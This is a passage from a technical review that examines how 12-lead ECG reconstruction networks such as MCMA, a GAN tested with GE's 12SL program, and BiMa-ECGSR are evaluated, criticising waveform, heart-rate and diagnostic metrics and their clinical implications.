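$$\overline{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{144}\sum_{i=1}^{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12}\text{MSE}_{ij}, \qquad \overline{\text{PCC}} = \frac{1}{144}\sum_{i=1}^{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12}\text{PCC}_{ij}.$$

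The feature-level check relies on the fact that all twelve leads record the same heartbeats, so they should all give the same heart rate. A program locates the R waves in each generated lead. If lead $j$ has $n$ R waves at times $R_{1,j}, \dots, R_{n,j}$ in seconds, its mean heart rate in beats per minute is

$$\text{MHR}_j = \frac{60\,(n-1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(R_{i+1,j} - R_{i,j})}.$$

The benchmark then measures how far the twelve heart rates differ from each other. With $\overline{\text{MHR}}$ as their average, it reports

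$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{12}\sum_{j=1}^{12}\big(\text{MHR}_j - \overline{\text{MHR}}\big)^2}, \qquad \text{CV} = \frac{\text{SD}}{\overline{\text{MHR}}}, \qquad \text{Range} = \max_j \text{MHR}_j - \min_j \text{MHR}_j.$$

Lower values count as better on all three.

For the diagnostic level, Chen and colleagues used Ribeiro and colleagues' network as a fixed classifier, a diagnostic model trained only on real ECGs and applied unchanged to generated ones. They took a single lead from each of the 827 CODE-test ECGs, generated all twelve leads with MCMA and ran the classifier on the result. They scored its output against the cardiologists' labels, using F1 macro-averaged over the six diagnoses. For comparison, they ran the classifier on the real twelve-lead ECGs, and on the single lead with the other eleven channels set to zero.

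### The main results

MCMA had a mean MSE of 0.0175 mV² and a mean PCC of 0.7772 on the PTB-XL test set, and 0.0654 mV² and 0.7287 on CPSC2018, which was not used in training. The macro F1 was 0.8223 for ECGs reconstructed from lead I and 0.8410 for those reconstructed from lead II, compared with 0.8872 for the real ECGs.

These figures come from the article's tables. Its abstract gives 0.8233 for lead I, and its discussion gives 0.8319, which is the score of an earlier version of MCMA in a July 2024 preprint by Chen and colleagues.

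The results for each input lead are below. MSE, PCC and the heart-rate SD come from PTB-XL, and the F1 scores come from CODE-test.

| Input lead | MSE (mV²) | PCC | Heart-rate SD (bpm) | F1, eleven empty channels | F1, MCMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.0177 | 0.791 | 1.12 | 0.182 | 0.822 |
| II | 0.0178 | 0.809 | 1.01 | 0.033 | 0.841 |
| III | 0.0197 | 0.812 | 1.20 | 0.011 | 0.684 |
| aVR | 0.0172 | 0.779 | 1.08 | 0 | 0.435 |
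| aVL | 0.0185 | 0.815 | 1.19 | 0 | 0.591 |
| aVF | 0.0188 | 0.820 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.522 |
| V1 | 0.0190 | 0.718 | 0.99 | 0.257 | 0.815 |
| V2 | 0.0168 | 0.732 | 0.96 | 0.089 | 0.782 |
| V3 | 0.0156 | 0.740 | 1.08 | 0.147 | 0.801 |
| V4 | 0.0156 | 0.763 | 0.93 | 0.017 | 0.809 |
| V5 | 0.0162 | 0.775 | 1.03 | 0 | 0.785 |
| V6 | 0.0171 | 0.773 | 1.06 | 0.009 | 0.772 |

### What the waveform averages contain

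An MSE of 0.0175 mV² corresponds to an RMSE of 0.13 mV, which is more than the common threshold for ST elevation. This MSE also slightly understates the reconstruction error, because 12 of the 144 scores compare the output with a lead that the model received as input. Without those 12, the mean MSE is 0.0183 mV² and the mean PCC drops from 0.777 to 0.758.

The hardest lead to reconstruct depends on whether the metric is MSE or PCC. Averaged over all inputs, lead III has by far the lowest PCC, at 0.50, but its MSE of 0.0135 is better than average, probably because its waves tend to be small. MSE alone would therefore hide how poorly the model reconstructs lead III. V2 has the highest MSE, 0.0426, with a PCC of 0.77.

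The step from PTB-XL to CPSC2018 is even more misleading. The MSE almost quadruples, while the PCC falls by only 0.05. An exact formula connects the two measures. With $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ for the means of the real and generated traces, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_g$ for their standard deviations,

$$\text{MSE} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2 + 2\,\sigma_r\sigma_g\,(1 - \text{PCC}).$$

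The first term measures the difference in offset, the second the difference in size and the third the difference in shape. On CPSC2018, MCMA received V6 as input and reconstructed it with a PCC of 0.986 but an MSE of 0.123 mV². If both traces had a standard deviation of 0.3 mV, a PCC of 0.986 would account for an MSE of only about 0.0025 mV², so nearly all of the MSE would come from offset or size. On PTB-XL, the same task gave almost the same PCC, 0.987, but an MSE of 0.008 mV².

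Much of the high MSE on CPSC2018 could therefore come from a shifted baseline, which is harmless, or from a wrong voltage, which would matter for a diagnosis such as hypertrophy, so it doesn't mean that the waves are four times as distorted. Readers can't distinguish these causes from the published scores, but they could if the three terms were reported separately.

### Equal heart rates can still be wrong

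The heart rates in MCMA's twelve leads are closer together than those in real ECGs. The mean standard deviation across leads is 1.05 beats per minute for MCMA and 2.21 for the real recordings on PTB-XL, and 0.95 and 2.13 on CPSC2018. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noise removal. Noise in one real lead can make the wave-finding program miss an R wave or detect one that isn't there.

The explanation is plausible, because a single missed R wave can produce such an SD. Suppose a ten-second ECG has 13 R waves, 0.8 seconds apart, so that every lead has a mean heart rate of 75 beats per minute. If the program misses one R wave in the middle of one lead, that lead's mean drops to 68.75, and the SD across the twelve leads rises from 0 to 1.7.

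But a low SD doesn't show that the rate is correct. A program would have an SD of zero if it copied lead I into all twelve rows, or if it returned the same normal heartbeat at 60 beats per minute for every patient and lead. MCMA generates all its leads from one input with one network, so their R waves would tend to line up even if they were in the wrong place. Real ECGs can score worse on this check because noise affects some leads more than others.

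The mean heart rate also hides an irregular rhythm. The intervals in the denominator of its formula add up to the time from the first R wave to the last, so everything in between cancels out:

$$\text{MHR}_j = \frac{60\,(n-1)}{R_{n,j} - R_{1,j}}.$$

This formula gives a rate of 75 beats per minute for evenly spaced R waves at 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2 seconds, and the same rate for unevenly spaced R waves at 0, 0.5, 1.6, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* notes that programs for detecting atrial fibrillation rely mainly on irregular intervals between R waves, and the formula discards that information.

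A better check would compare each generated lead with the real one, and Chen and colleagues did this for lead I in the preprint. Its figures apply to the earlier version of MCMA and give the average difference between generated and real values, which varied with the input lead:

| Feature in lead I | Average difference from the real ECG |
|---|---|
| Mean heart rate | 0.8 to 1.2% |
| PR interval | 4 to 7% |
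| QT interval | 3 to 6% |
| QRS amplitude | 35 to 46% |
| T-wave amplitude | 39 to 57% |
| Heart-rate variation | 29 to 85% |

The mean heart rate was close to correct, which the SD alone could not have shown. The voltages were far off, though the preprint describes the features as "extremely close" to the real ones. Even when the model only had to reproduce the lead I it was given, the QRS amplitude was off by an average of 0.26 mV, compared with a typical height of 0.85 mV. The PCC for that task was 0.976 and the MSE was 0.0035 mV².

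The artificial heartbeat from the previous section shows how the MSE can be so small despite such a large error. Lowering its R wave by 0.26 mV adds 0.26² × 80/3 = 1.8 mV²·ms to the squared error, or 0.0023 mV² averaged over the 800 ms beat.

The published article's main text no longer includes these measurements. In the preprint, Chen and colleagues explain that they concentrated on heart rate because R waves are easy to find in every lead, while subtler features are not. The difficulty is real, but it means the benchmark's feature-level check covers only the feature the model was least likely to get wrong.

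### Where the levels disagree

Chen and colleagues compared MCMA with three GANs that also start from lead I. Seo and colleagues developed one, Joo and colleagues developed another, and the third is an earlier model by Zhan and colleagues, from Chen's own group.

| Model | MSE (PTB-XL) | PCC (PTB-XL) | Heart-rate SD (PTB-XL) | Macro F1 (CODE-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCMA | 0.0177 | 0.791 | 1.12 | 0.822 |
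| Seo and colleagues | 0.0279 | 0.789 | 1.89 | 0.830 |
| Zhan and colleagues | 0.0286 | 0.778 | 2.70 | 0.842 |
| Joo and colleagues | 0.0378 | 0.720 | 2.69 | 0.773 |

MCMA ranks first on both waveform measures and on heart rate, but third on diagnosis. Zhan and colleagues' model has the best diagnostic F1, although its MSE is 60 percent higher than MCMA's and its heart-rate SD is the largest of the four models.

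One reason to expect such a result is that a network trained on MSE alone moves toward the average of all similar patients, while the discriminator in a GAN penalizes traces that look too average. A GAN may therefore keep a distinctive shape that the classifier recognizes, even if its voltages are less accurate sample by sample. The codebook-based framework for atrial fibrillation addresses a similar concern, that a network optimized for signal fidelity may discard what a classifier needs, by training one model for both tasks.

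The levels sometimes rank models the same way. The model by Joo and colleagues has the worst MSE, PCC and F1. With lead II as input, MCMA beats a network by Garg and colleagues on MSE (0.0178 against 0.0292), PCC (0.809 against 0.798) and F1 (0.841 against 0.781).

The choice of input lead produces a much larger disagreement between the waveform metrics and F1. With aVR as input, the MSE is lower than with V1 (0.0172 against 0.0190) and the PCC is higher (0.779 against 0.718). The same holds on CPSC2018. Yet the F1 is 0.435 from aVR and 0.815 from V1. Input aVF has the highest PCC of all twelve leads and the second-lowest F1. Across the twelve inputs, PCC and F1 have a correlation of about −0.46, so inputs with higher PCC tended to give worse diagnoses. Twelve points are too few to establish a negative relation, but they give no reason to choose an input lead by its PCC. MSE and F1 are related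 in the expected direction, but only weakly (about −0.33).

Part of this comes from averaging PCC across leads. V1 has a low average largely because it carries little information about lead III (0.25) and aVF (0.47). But doctors use V1, among other leads, to look for bundle branch block, and two of the six diagnoses are bundle branch blocks.

That does not explain why aVR does so badly. On PTB-XL, the reconstruction from aVR had a PCC of at least 0.90 in leads I, II, V5 and V6, and it was better than the reconstruction from V1 in leads V3 to V6. The three lowest F1 scores belong to aVR, aVL and aVF, which record from the same three electrodes as leads I and II. If the two datasets store these three leads in a different order or with a different sign, MCMA would receive the wrong input, and F1 would drop sharply because of data formatting rather than anything in the heart's activity. This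 is only a guess, but the pattern is odd enough to check.

In all of these comparisons, the waveform scores come from PTB-XL and CPSC2018, while the F1 scores come from CODE-test. Some of the disagreement between levels may therefore come from differences in patients and recording devices. CODE-test has all twelve real leads, so anyone can compute MSE and PCC on the same 827 ECGs used for the F1 scores. If the MSE from aVR were very high there, the two levels would agree.

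The two versions of MCMA can be compared on the same datasets. Between the July and December 2024 versions, the MSE for lead II barely changed, from 0.0179 to 0.0178, but the F1 rose from 0.782 to 0.841. For lead I, the MSE and PCC both improved slightly, while the F1 fell from 0.832 to 0.822.

### Thirteen patients with atrial fibrillation

We can recover the counts behind the 0.8223 for lead I from the published precision and recall for each diagnosis. In this table, the figures for real ECGs come from Ribeiro and colleagues, and those for MCMA come from Chen and colleagues.

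| Diagnosis | Real ECGs: detected | Real ECGs: false alarms | MCMA from lead I: detected | MCMA from lead I: false alarms | F1, real | F1, MCMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree AV block | 26 of 28 | 4 | 21 of 28 | 3 | 0.897 | 0.808 |
| Right bundle branch block | 34 of 34 | 4 | 29 of 34 | 4 | 0.944 | 0.866 |
| Left bundle branch block | 30 of 30 | 0 | 26 of 30 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| Slow heart rate | 15 of 16 | 3 | 16 of 16 | 6 | 0.882 | 0.842 |
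| Atrial fibrillation | 10 of 13 | 0 | 7 of 13 | 5 | 0.870 | 0.560 |
| Fast heart rate | 36 of 37 | 2 | 35 of 37 | 2 | 0.960 | 0.946 |

(The scores for fast heart rate fit 37 cases, one more than the dataset description lists.)

The classifier still recognized slow and fast heart rates well in the reconstructed ECGs, as expected, since the measured lead shows every beat. But it detected only 7 of 13 cases of atrial fibrillation, a recall of 0.54, and 5 of its 12 positive results for the condition were false. The macro average of 0.82 obscures this weakness. Without atrial fibrillation, it would be 0.87.

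Thirteen patients are also too few for a precise estimate. By Wilson's method, the 95 percent confidence interval for a recall of 7 in 13 runs from about 0.29 to 0.77. The true recall could be low enough to make the system useless for atrial fibrillation, or as high as the 10 in 13 on real ECGs.

The low recall matters because people use smartwatches, which record lead I, to look for atrial fibrillation. The short segments that MCMA processes may contribute to the low recall. Two or three beats are often too few to show that a rhythm is irregular, and a network trained on MSE will tend to add the P wave that most patients have. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

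The small number of patients also weakens the comparison between MCMA and the model of Zhan and colleagues. If the classifier had detected two more of the 13 patients, MCMA's macro F1 would have risen from 0.822 to 0.840, nearly matching the other model's 0.842. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model of Zhan and colleagues is better, though it is still good evidence that a much higher MSE need not mean worse diagnoses. The 0.38 gap between aVR and V1 is far too large to result from a few patients being classified differently.

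Ribeiro and colleagues had the same problem when they compared their network with doctors in training on these 827 ECGs. The network had an F1 of 0.870 for atrial fibrillation and the cardiology residents had 0.769, but for most diagnoses the differences were not statistically significant. They attributed this to the rare diagnoses.

The reference score is uncertain too. The six F1 scores that Ribeiro and colleagues published for real ECGs average 0.93, but Chen and colleagues report 0.887 for the same classifier and the same ECGs. Different alarm thresholds or different signal preparation could explain the gap. At 0.04, it is almost as large as the 0.046 loss that Chen and colleagues report for reconstruction from lead II.

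Thresholds also affect the comparison between real and generated ECGs. Ribeiro and colleagues chose the threshold for each diagnosis to maximize F1 on these same 827 ECGs, which favors the real recordings. If reconstruction makes all the classifier's outputs slightly lower, F1 can fall even though the classifier still ranks the patients in the right order. Reporting AUROC as well would distinguish this shift from a worse ranking.

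A macro F1 also doesn't show whether the classifier gives each patient the same diagnosis before and after reconstruction. After reconstruction, the classifier could miss a bundle branch block it had detected in one patient and detect one it had missed in another, leaving the score unchanged. A table of paired results, or Cohen's kappa between the two sets of diagnoses, would reveal these changes. Chen and colleagues say that clinicians still need to judge whether they could reach an equivalent diagnosis from the generated ECG.

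More patients and more diagnoses would help with most of these problems. *CODE-II* provides a test set and a network trained on all 66 of its diagnostic classes, so a researcher could repeat the experiment on a much broader range of diagnoses with little change to the design.

### A baseline with eleven empty channels

Chen and colleagues also report how much MCMA improves on the single lead it starts from. For lead I, the F1 rises from 0.182 to 0.822.

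The score of 0.182 comes from giving the twelve-lead classifier lead I, with zeros in the other eleven channels. The classifier was trained on complete ECGs, and most of this input is blank. With only V5 or aVF filled in, it flagged none of the 827 ECGs, so its F1 was zero. V5 certainly contains a heart rate, so the zero reflects the classifier's lack of training on this kind of input.

As a result, the reported gain depends heavily on how badly the classifier handles the blank channels. The gain is larger for V5 (0.785) than for lead I, even though the reconstruction from V5 leads to worse diagnoses.

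A fair comparison would require training a second classifier on lead I alone, with the same patients and labels, and testing it on the same 827 ECGs. This classifier might do well, since four of the six diagnoses in CODE-test depend on heart rate, beat regularity or the PR interval, which one good lead can show. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a single-lead network, given enough training data, outperformed practicing cardiologists. Lomoio and colleagues point out that reconstruction cannot add diagnostic information that the measured leads lack. If the lead I classifier reached an F1 of 0.85, reconstruction would have no advantage in accuracy for these six diagnoses.

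The blank-channel test does have a narrower, practical use for hospitals that have a twelve-lead classifier and cannot retrain it. Running a smartwatch recording through MCMA first, instead of padding it with zeros, would make the classifier far more useful for most of the six diagnoses, with atrial fibrillation the clear exception.

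## Reconstructed leads measured with a hospital algorithm

The feature-level check in ECGGenEval covers only heart rate, which can be measured from a single lead. In *Evaluating the feasibility of 12-lead electrocardiogram reconstruction from limited leads*, Presacan, Dorobanţiu and colleagues (2025) also checked intervals and wave heights. They ran real and reconstructed ECGs through a commercial program that hospitals use, and compared the measurements patient by patient. Heart rate and the QT interval were almost unchanged. Wave heights in the chest leads were mostly wrong, even though the reconstructed ECGs looked natural.

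### The networks and the measuring program

The study used the 9,514 ECGs labeled "normal" in PTB-XL, with 7,611 for training, 951 for tuning and 952 for testing. One version of the network received lead I and generated lead II and the six chest leads. Another received leads I and II and generated only the chest leads.

Presacan and colleagues trained each version both as a U-Net and as a GAN. The U-Net, which shortens and re-expands the signal much as MCMA does, was trained to minimize MSE. The GAN used a U-Net as its generator, and its training objective combined the discriminator's score with the average absolute error. The GAN did slightly better, so the paper's main results and the figures below come from it.

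The measuring program was 12SL, part of GE Healthcare's MUSE system. It dates from 1980 and was the first commercial program to analyze all twelve leads together, according to GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician's Guide* (2019). In the United States it is cleared to give a first interpretation, which a physician then confirms or corrects.

GE Healthcare's *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Statement of Validation and Accuracy* (2007) lists heart rate, PR interval, QRS duration and QT interval as global measurements, with one value for the whole ECG. The program measures QT using reference points from all twelve leads, according to a GE brochure. It finds the waves in each lead separately and measures their heights from the voltage at the start of the QRS complex, as *12SL Wave Measurement* describes. The reconstructed ECGs presumably still contained the real lead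 I, which would have helped 12SL find the right intervals but could not have helped it measure the height of a wave in V3.

### Intervals

These results for reconstruction from lead I include the mean and standard deviation of each measurement. R² is the squared correlation between real and reconstructed values across the 952 ECGs.

| Measurement | Real ECGs | Reconstructed | R² | Error, 5th to 95th percentile |
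|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR interval (ms) | 886 ± 161 | 887 ± 164 | 0.97 | 0 to 2 |
| QT interval (ms) | 397 ± 30 | 399 ± 31 | 0.91 | −10 to 17 |
| PR interval (ms) | 160 ± 23 | 160 ± 20 | 0.66 | −22 to 20 |
| QRS duration (ms) | 91 ± 9 | 90 ± 7 | 0.20 | −16 to 14 |
| R wave in V3 (µV) | 856 ± 477 | 726 ± 132 | 0.05 | −953 to 479 |
| S wave in V3 (µV) | 894 ± 427 | 703 ± 123 | 0.04 | −917 to 430 |
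| T wave in V3 (µV) | 481 ± 227 | 430 ± 123 | 0.20 | −412 to 249 |
| ST level in V3 (µV) | 73 ± 66 | 72 ± 36 | 0.49 | −195 to 100 |
| R wave in V6 (µV) | 1,073 ± 325 | 1,106 ± 192 | 0.09 | −554 to 513 |

The RR interval, the time between R waves, is correct to within 2 ms in most patients. The errors in QT and QRS duration are about the same size, with the middle 90 percent spanning 27 ms for QT and 30 ms for QRS. R² is much higher for QT (0.91) than for QRS duration (0.20) because healthy people differ a lot in QT and very little in QRS duration, so the same error is larger relative to the differences between them. If the test had included patients with bundle branch block, whose QRS complexes are much longer, the R² for QRS duration would probably have been higher with no improvement in the network.

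An error of this size can still matter. Presacan and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration treats a QT prolongation of 10 ms as clinically significant. They apply the same standard to the GAN by Seo and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues compared with MCMA. For that GAN, 95 percent of QT errors lay within about ±130 ms, and 95 percent of QRS duration errors lay within about ±30 ms. A QRS error of about 30 ms is enough to produce a false bundle branch block.

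### Wave heights

Presacan and colleagues compared the means with a t-test and the variances with an F-test. A study needs both because a model that gave every patient the mean value from the real ECGs would pass the t-test. For the ST level in V3, the mean was 73 µV in the real ECGs and 72 µV in the reconstructed ones, and the t-test found no significant difference. But the standard deviation fell from 66 to 36 µV.

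For the R wave in V3, the standard deviation fell from 477 to 132 µV. The mean was also 130 µV too low. With $g$ for the generated height and $y$ for the real one, the published figures imply an error variance of

$$\mathrm{Var}(g - y) = 132^2 + 477^2 - 2\sqrt{0.05} \times 132 \times 477 \approx 216{,}800 \text{ µV}^2.$$

Including the 130 µV bias, the network's root-mean-square error was 483 µV. Giving every patient the real average of 856 µV would have produced an error of 477 µV, so the network was no better than a constant for this measurement.

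The waveform scores look much better. In V3 the average RMSE was 136 µV and the real signal had a standard deviation of 231 µV, so the network reproduced roughly 65 percent of the variation along the trace. It reproduced only 5 percent of the variation in R height between patients.

The discriminator did not prevent this. An R wave of about 0.73 mV is ordinary in V3, so it gives a discriminator little basis for rejecting any single ECG. The absolute-error term in the objective also pulls each estimate toward the middle of the plausible range.

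### What the errors could do to a reading

In one patient in twenty, the reconstructed R wave in V3 was at least 0.953 mV too low, which is more than the wave's average height. In another one in twenty, it was at least 0.479 mV too high. R waves normally grow from V1 toward V4, and a very small one in V3, below about 0.3 mV, can be a sign of an old infarction in the front wall of the heart. A height of 0.3 mV is 1.2 standard deviations below the mean in the real ECGs but 3.2 below the mean in the reconstructed ones, so the reconstructed ECGs would almost never show this sign.

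*From one to twelve* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which studies another network that starts from lead I, gives the Cornell criterion for hypertrophy: the R wave in aVL plus the S wave in V3 must reach 2.8 mV in men or 2.0 mV in women. A man with 0.8 mV in aVL and 2.1 mV in V3 meets it. In the ECGs that Presacan and colleagues generated, an S wave in V3 three standard deviations above the mean is only 1.07 mV deep. With that S wave and the correct value in aVL, his sum would be 1.87 mV, too low to meet the criterion.

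For the ST level in V3, the middle 90 percent of errors ran from −0.195 to +0.100 mV, enough to raise a flat ST segment to the common threshold of 0.1 mV or to erase a real elevation. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Wearable 12-Lead Electrocardiographic Platform* (2026) describes a recording with elevations of 0.194, 0.262 and 0.163 mV in V1, V2 and V3. If each lead had its own 5th-percentile error, the reconstructed values would be 0.106, 0.032 and −0.032 mV, and only V1 would still reach the threshold. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Systematic benchmark of reduced-lead configurations for 12-lead ECG reconstruction* that guidelines require ST elevation in two neighboring leads to diagnose this type of infarction.

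All these errors come from recordings of healthy hearts. Presacan and colleagues warn that the result could be worse for an infarction at right angles to the input lead, because the network would fill the affected chest leads with the population's normal ST levels. They also speculate that a network trained only on infarction patients would add signs of infarction to healthy people's ECGs. Both warnings are plausible, but the study didn't test them.

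### Why the errors follow the true values

The third test plots each error against the patient's true value. For the R wave in V3, the network overestimated small waves and underestimated large ones, and the squared correlation between error and true height was 0.92. Presacan and colleagues take this as evidence of regression to the mean, and argue that errors should not depend on the true amplitude.

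An ideal predictor would fail this test too. As derived earlier, if a model gives each patient the average of all patients with similar inputs, the squared correlation between error and true value is 1 − R². With an R² of 0.05, this is 0.95, slightly above the study's 0.92. The ideal predictor's estimates would have a standard deviation of √0.05 × 477 = 107 µV, so the network's 132 µV is not unusually small. The pattern follows from how little the network could learn about V3 from lead I and doesn't by itself suggest that the network is faulty.

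It also doesn't rule out a weakness in the network, because the formula uses the R² of 0.05 as an input. A better network might extract more information from lead I, which would raise R² and weaken the dependence of the errors on the true values.

Lomoio and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model might counter the shrunken amplitudes, because it generates one plausible ECG instead of an average. A perfect model of this kind would give R heights in V3 the right standard deviation across patients, 477 µV. But if lead I explains only 5 percent of the variance, the height the model generates for a particular patient would be mostly random. The reconstructions would be less accurate for individual patients, with the standard deviation of the error rising from 465 to 657 µV.

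Lomoio and colleagues did not measure this, because they rescaled every lead to the same standard deviation. They did find the expected loss of waveform accuracy. Starting from lead II, their regression model had a median correlation of 0.914, while a diffusion model with the same network design had 0.862 when generating the ECG in six steps.

### Leads that agree too well

The last test checks whether the reconstruction preserves the relations between leads. In real ECGs, the height of the R wave in lead I barely predicts its height in V3, with an R² of 0.04. In the reconstructed ECGs, the R² was 0.49. Presacan and colleagues conclude that the GAN relies too much on the input lead.

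The regression slopes suggest a different explanation. A slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations, so when the R wave in lead I is one standard deviation taller, the R wave in V3 is on average √0.04 × 477 = 95 µV taller in the real ECGs and √0.49 × 132 = 92 µV taller in the reconstructed ones. The network therefore learned the average relation between the two leads almost exactly but left out the scatter around it, which lead I does not determine. Researchers who used such ECGs as data would still find a strong link between the two leads that real patients don't have.

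The geometry of the leads helps to explain this. Lead I runs from one arm to the other, while V3 mostly records activity toward the front of the chest, nearly at right angles to lead I. Lead II adds the vertical direction but hardly any information about front and back. With both leads as input, R² for the R wave in V3 rose only from 0.05 to 0.06. In V6, which is much closer to the plane of the limb leads, R² rose from 0.09 to 0.47 for the R wave and from 0.16 to 0.55 for the S wave. According to the abstract, a second lead brings no significant improvement, which fits the results for V3 but not V6.

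### Some diagnoses are easy to preserve

Presacan and colleagues conclude that reconstruction from one or two leads is unsuitable for clinical use. Earlier studies reached more favorable conclusions, partly because they tested different things. Joo and colleagues checked their GAN's reconstructed ECGs with a model that detects left and right bundle branch block and atrial fibrillation, and the model performed well on them. Presacan and colleagues find this unsurprising because many leads carry information about these three conditions. A network can preserve signs of them without reconstructing the chest leads accurately.

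The same objection applies to the diagnostic check in ECGGenEval, which includes these three conditions but neither infarction nor hypertrophy.

Results from Lomoio and colleagues support the objection. They reconstructed ECGs from lead I and ran a fixed classifier on them. For a set of mostly rhythm and conduction diagnoses, the classifier's macro AUROC was 0.920, close to the 0.945 it reached on real ECGs. For infarction, the AUROC dropped from 0.924 on real ECGs to 0.770 on reconstructed ones.

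Even for atrial fibrillation, an easy diagnosis, the classifier missed nearly half the cases in MCMA's reconstructions from lead I. A poor result on an easy diagnosis is therefore informative, but a good one is little evidence of how well the classifier would detect infarction or hypertrophy.

### How far the result extends

Presacan and colleagues call their network suboptimal and think more data or different settings might improve it. Another limitation is that they trained and tested it only on normal ECGs. Diseased hearts produce a wider range of voltages, and a network trained on their ECGs might learn relations that are absent from healthy ones.

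The paper counts the 9,514 ECGs as 9,514 patients, but some people in PTB-XL have several recordings. If a person's ECGs ended up in both the training and test sets, training on that person's other ECGs could have helped the network on the test and made the results look too good.

Later studies have tried to improve reconstruction by using diagnoses in training. Hu and colleagues trained one network both to reconstruct the leads from lead I and to classify the ECG. Adding classification raised the waveform correlation only from 0.663 to 0.673, and the confidence intervals overlap widely. They report that 95 percent of the errors in V3 lie within about ±0.5 mV and consider this accurate enough for judging large voltage patterns, such as those in hypertrophy.

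That argument is weak for two reasons. The limits cover every sample of the trace, including the long flat stretches, so errors at the peaks can be much larger. Hu and colleagues also converted the output back to millivolts using the mean and standard deviation of the real recording, which a smartwatch would not have for the missing leads. They agree with Presacan and colleagues about infarction, and rule out using their own network to screen for it. They describe the content of the unseen leads as a "population-prior imputation", meaning a best guess from the training data.

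Youssef and Singla (2026), in *Pathology-Aware Multi-View Contrastive Learning for Patient-Independent ECG Reconstruction*, start from leads I, II and V2, an easier task because V2 lies next to V3. They argue that reconstructions regress to the mean because chest shape varies between patients and the network has no information about it, so it averages over all the shapes that fit the input. They add a network that learns to give ECGs with the same diagnosis similar internal codes, and feed this code to the reconstruction network along with the leads. In V3, the share of variance explained along the trace rose from 0.670 to 0.744, and the mean RMSE over the five generated leads fell from 0.092 to 0.082 mV.

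This is a real improvement, but the code comes from the same three leads, so it contains no new information about the patient. It can help a network of limited size use its input better, but it can't lower the error of an ideal predictor. The abstract also reports an RMSE about 76 percent lower than that of an earlier model. The R² values for the two models, 0.752 and 0.707, would fit an RMSE reduction of about 8 percent, so the two studies probably expressed their errors on different scales. Youssef and Singla did not compare wave heights between patients, so it is unclear how much regression to the mean remains.

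Additional patient data could provide information that the leads lack. Nakanishi, Hirata and Kubota (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Lead ECG Reconstruction from Lead I with Metadata Integration*, added heart rate, QRS duration and the directions of the QRS complex and T wave to lead I. The average correlation rose from 0.763 to 0.792, but in the ST segment it barely changed, from 0.590 to 0.593. Adding heart rate alone raised the average to 0.785, which is most of the overall gain. Lead I already shows the heart rate, so some of the improvement may come from the larger network. Calculating the QRS and T wave directions normally takes at least two limb leads, but a smartwatch records only one.

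Nakanishi and colleagues also estimated how reliable each part of the output was. They ran the network 1,000 times on the same input, randomly switching off a fifth of the units in two of its layers each time, and used the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. They divided this by its maximum within each recording before comparing it with the error, so the result can show which part of a trace is doubtful but not which patient's trace is. Its correlation with the size of the error was between 0.55 and 0.81, depending on the lead. They say the estimates are not yet well enough calibrated for clinical use and the reconstructions are too inaccurate to detect disease reliably. *ImputeECG* still lists uncertainty estimates and safety checks for individual diseases as future work.

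A well-calibrated uncertainty estimate would sometimes show that a doctor should ignore the reconstruction. With an R² of 0.05, the 95 percent range for the R wave in V3 would be roughly ±0.9 mV around the reconstructed value, while the average wave is 0.86 mV high.

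## A fixed classifier reads real and reconstructed ECGs

Only some errors in wave height change a diagnosis, so a more direct check is to run the same diagnostic program on a patient's real and reconstructed ECGs. Chen and colleagues did this for MCMA, but with only 827 ECGs and six diagnoses, none of them infarction. In November 2026, Lomoio and colleagues published a much larger test of this kind for their own model, BiMa-ECGSR.

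### How the test works

Lomoio and colleagues trained a separate version of their network for each of six sets of measured leads:

- lead I, which a smartwatch records
- lead II, which bedside monitors often show
- leads I and II
- leads I, II and V1, which a five-electrode hospital monitor can record
- leads I, II and V2
- leads I, II, V1 and V4

They trained every version on the first eight parts of PTB-XL and tested it on the 2,198 ECGs in the tenth. Before scoring, they replaced the network's copies of the measured leads with the real recordings.

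The baseline was a linear filter that estimates each sample of a missing lead as a weighted sum of 101 samples from each measured lead, covering about 0.1 seconds on either side of the same moment. Estimating eleven leads from one takes only 1,111 weights. When leads I and II were both available, the baseline calculated the other limb leads with the exact formulas.

Lomoio and colleagues trained the classifier, a network, only on real PTB-XL ECGs and then left it unchanged. If they had retrained it on reconstructed ECGs, it could have adapted to defects in those ECGs. Results from a fixed classifier show what a hospital could expect from running a program it already owns on reconstructed ECGs. The main score is the macro AUROC over the five diagnostic groups in PTB-XL, which include infarction and hypertrophy.

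They also tested everything on 10,275 ECGs from Georgia in the United States and 43,559 from China. They used neither collection to train a model or choose its final version.

They used a paired bootstrap to measure uncertainty. The method draws ECGs at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size. It then calculates the AUROC for the real and the reconstructed versions of those ECGs and records the difference. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95 percent of the differences forms the confidence interval.

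Comparing real and reconstructed ECGs from the same patients makes a small difference in AUROC easier to detect. The AUROC was 0.908 (0.899 to 0.916) on ECGs reconstructed from four measured leads and 0.912 (0.903 to 0.920) on real ECGs. These intervals overlap almost completely, but the paired difference of −0.004 has an interval of −0.007 to −0.002, which excludes zero. If the two scores had come from different patients, the interval would have been about −0.016 to 0.008. Pairing narrows the interval because a set with many difficult patients lowers both scores, and that effect cancels in the difference.

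### One chest lead makes most of the difference

| Measured leads | Chest-lead PCC, network | Chest-lead PCC, linear filter | AUROC, network | AUROC, linear filter | Network minus real ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.919 | 0.783 | 0.818 | 0.780 | −0.094 |
| II | 0.917 | 0.785 | 0.843 | 0.787 | −0.069 |
| I, II | 0.939 | 0.849 | 0.878 | 0.859 | −0.034 |
| I, II, V1 | 0.964 | 0.930 | 0.903 | 0.897 | −0.009 |
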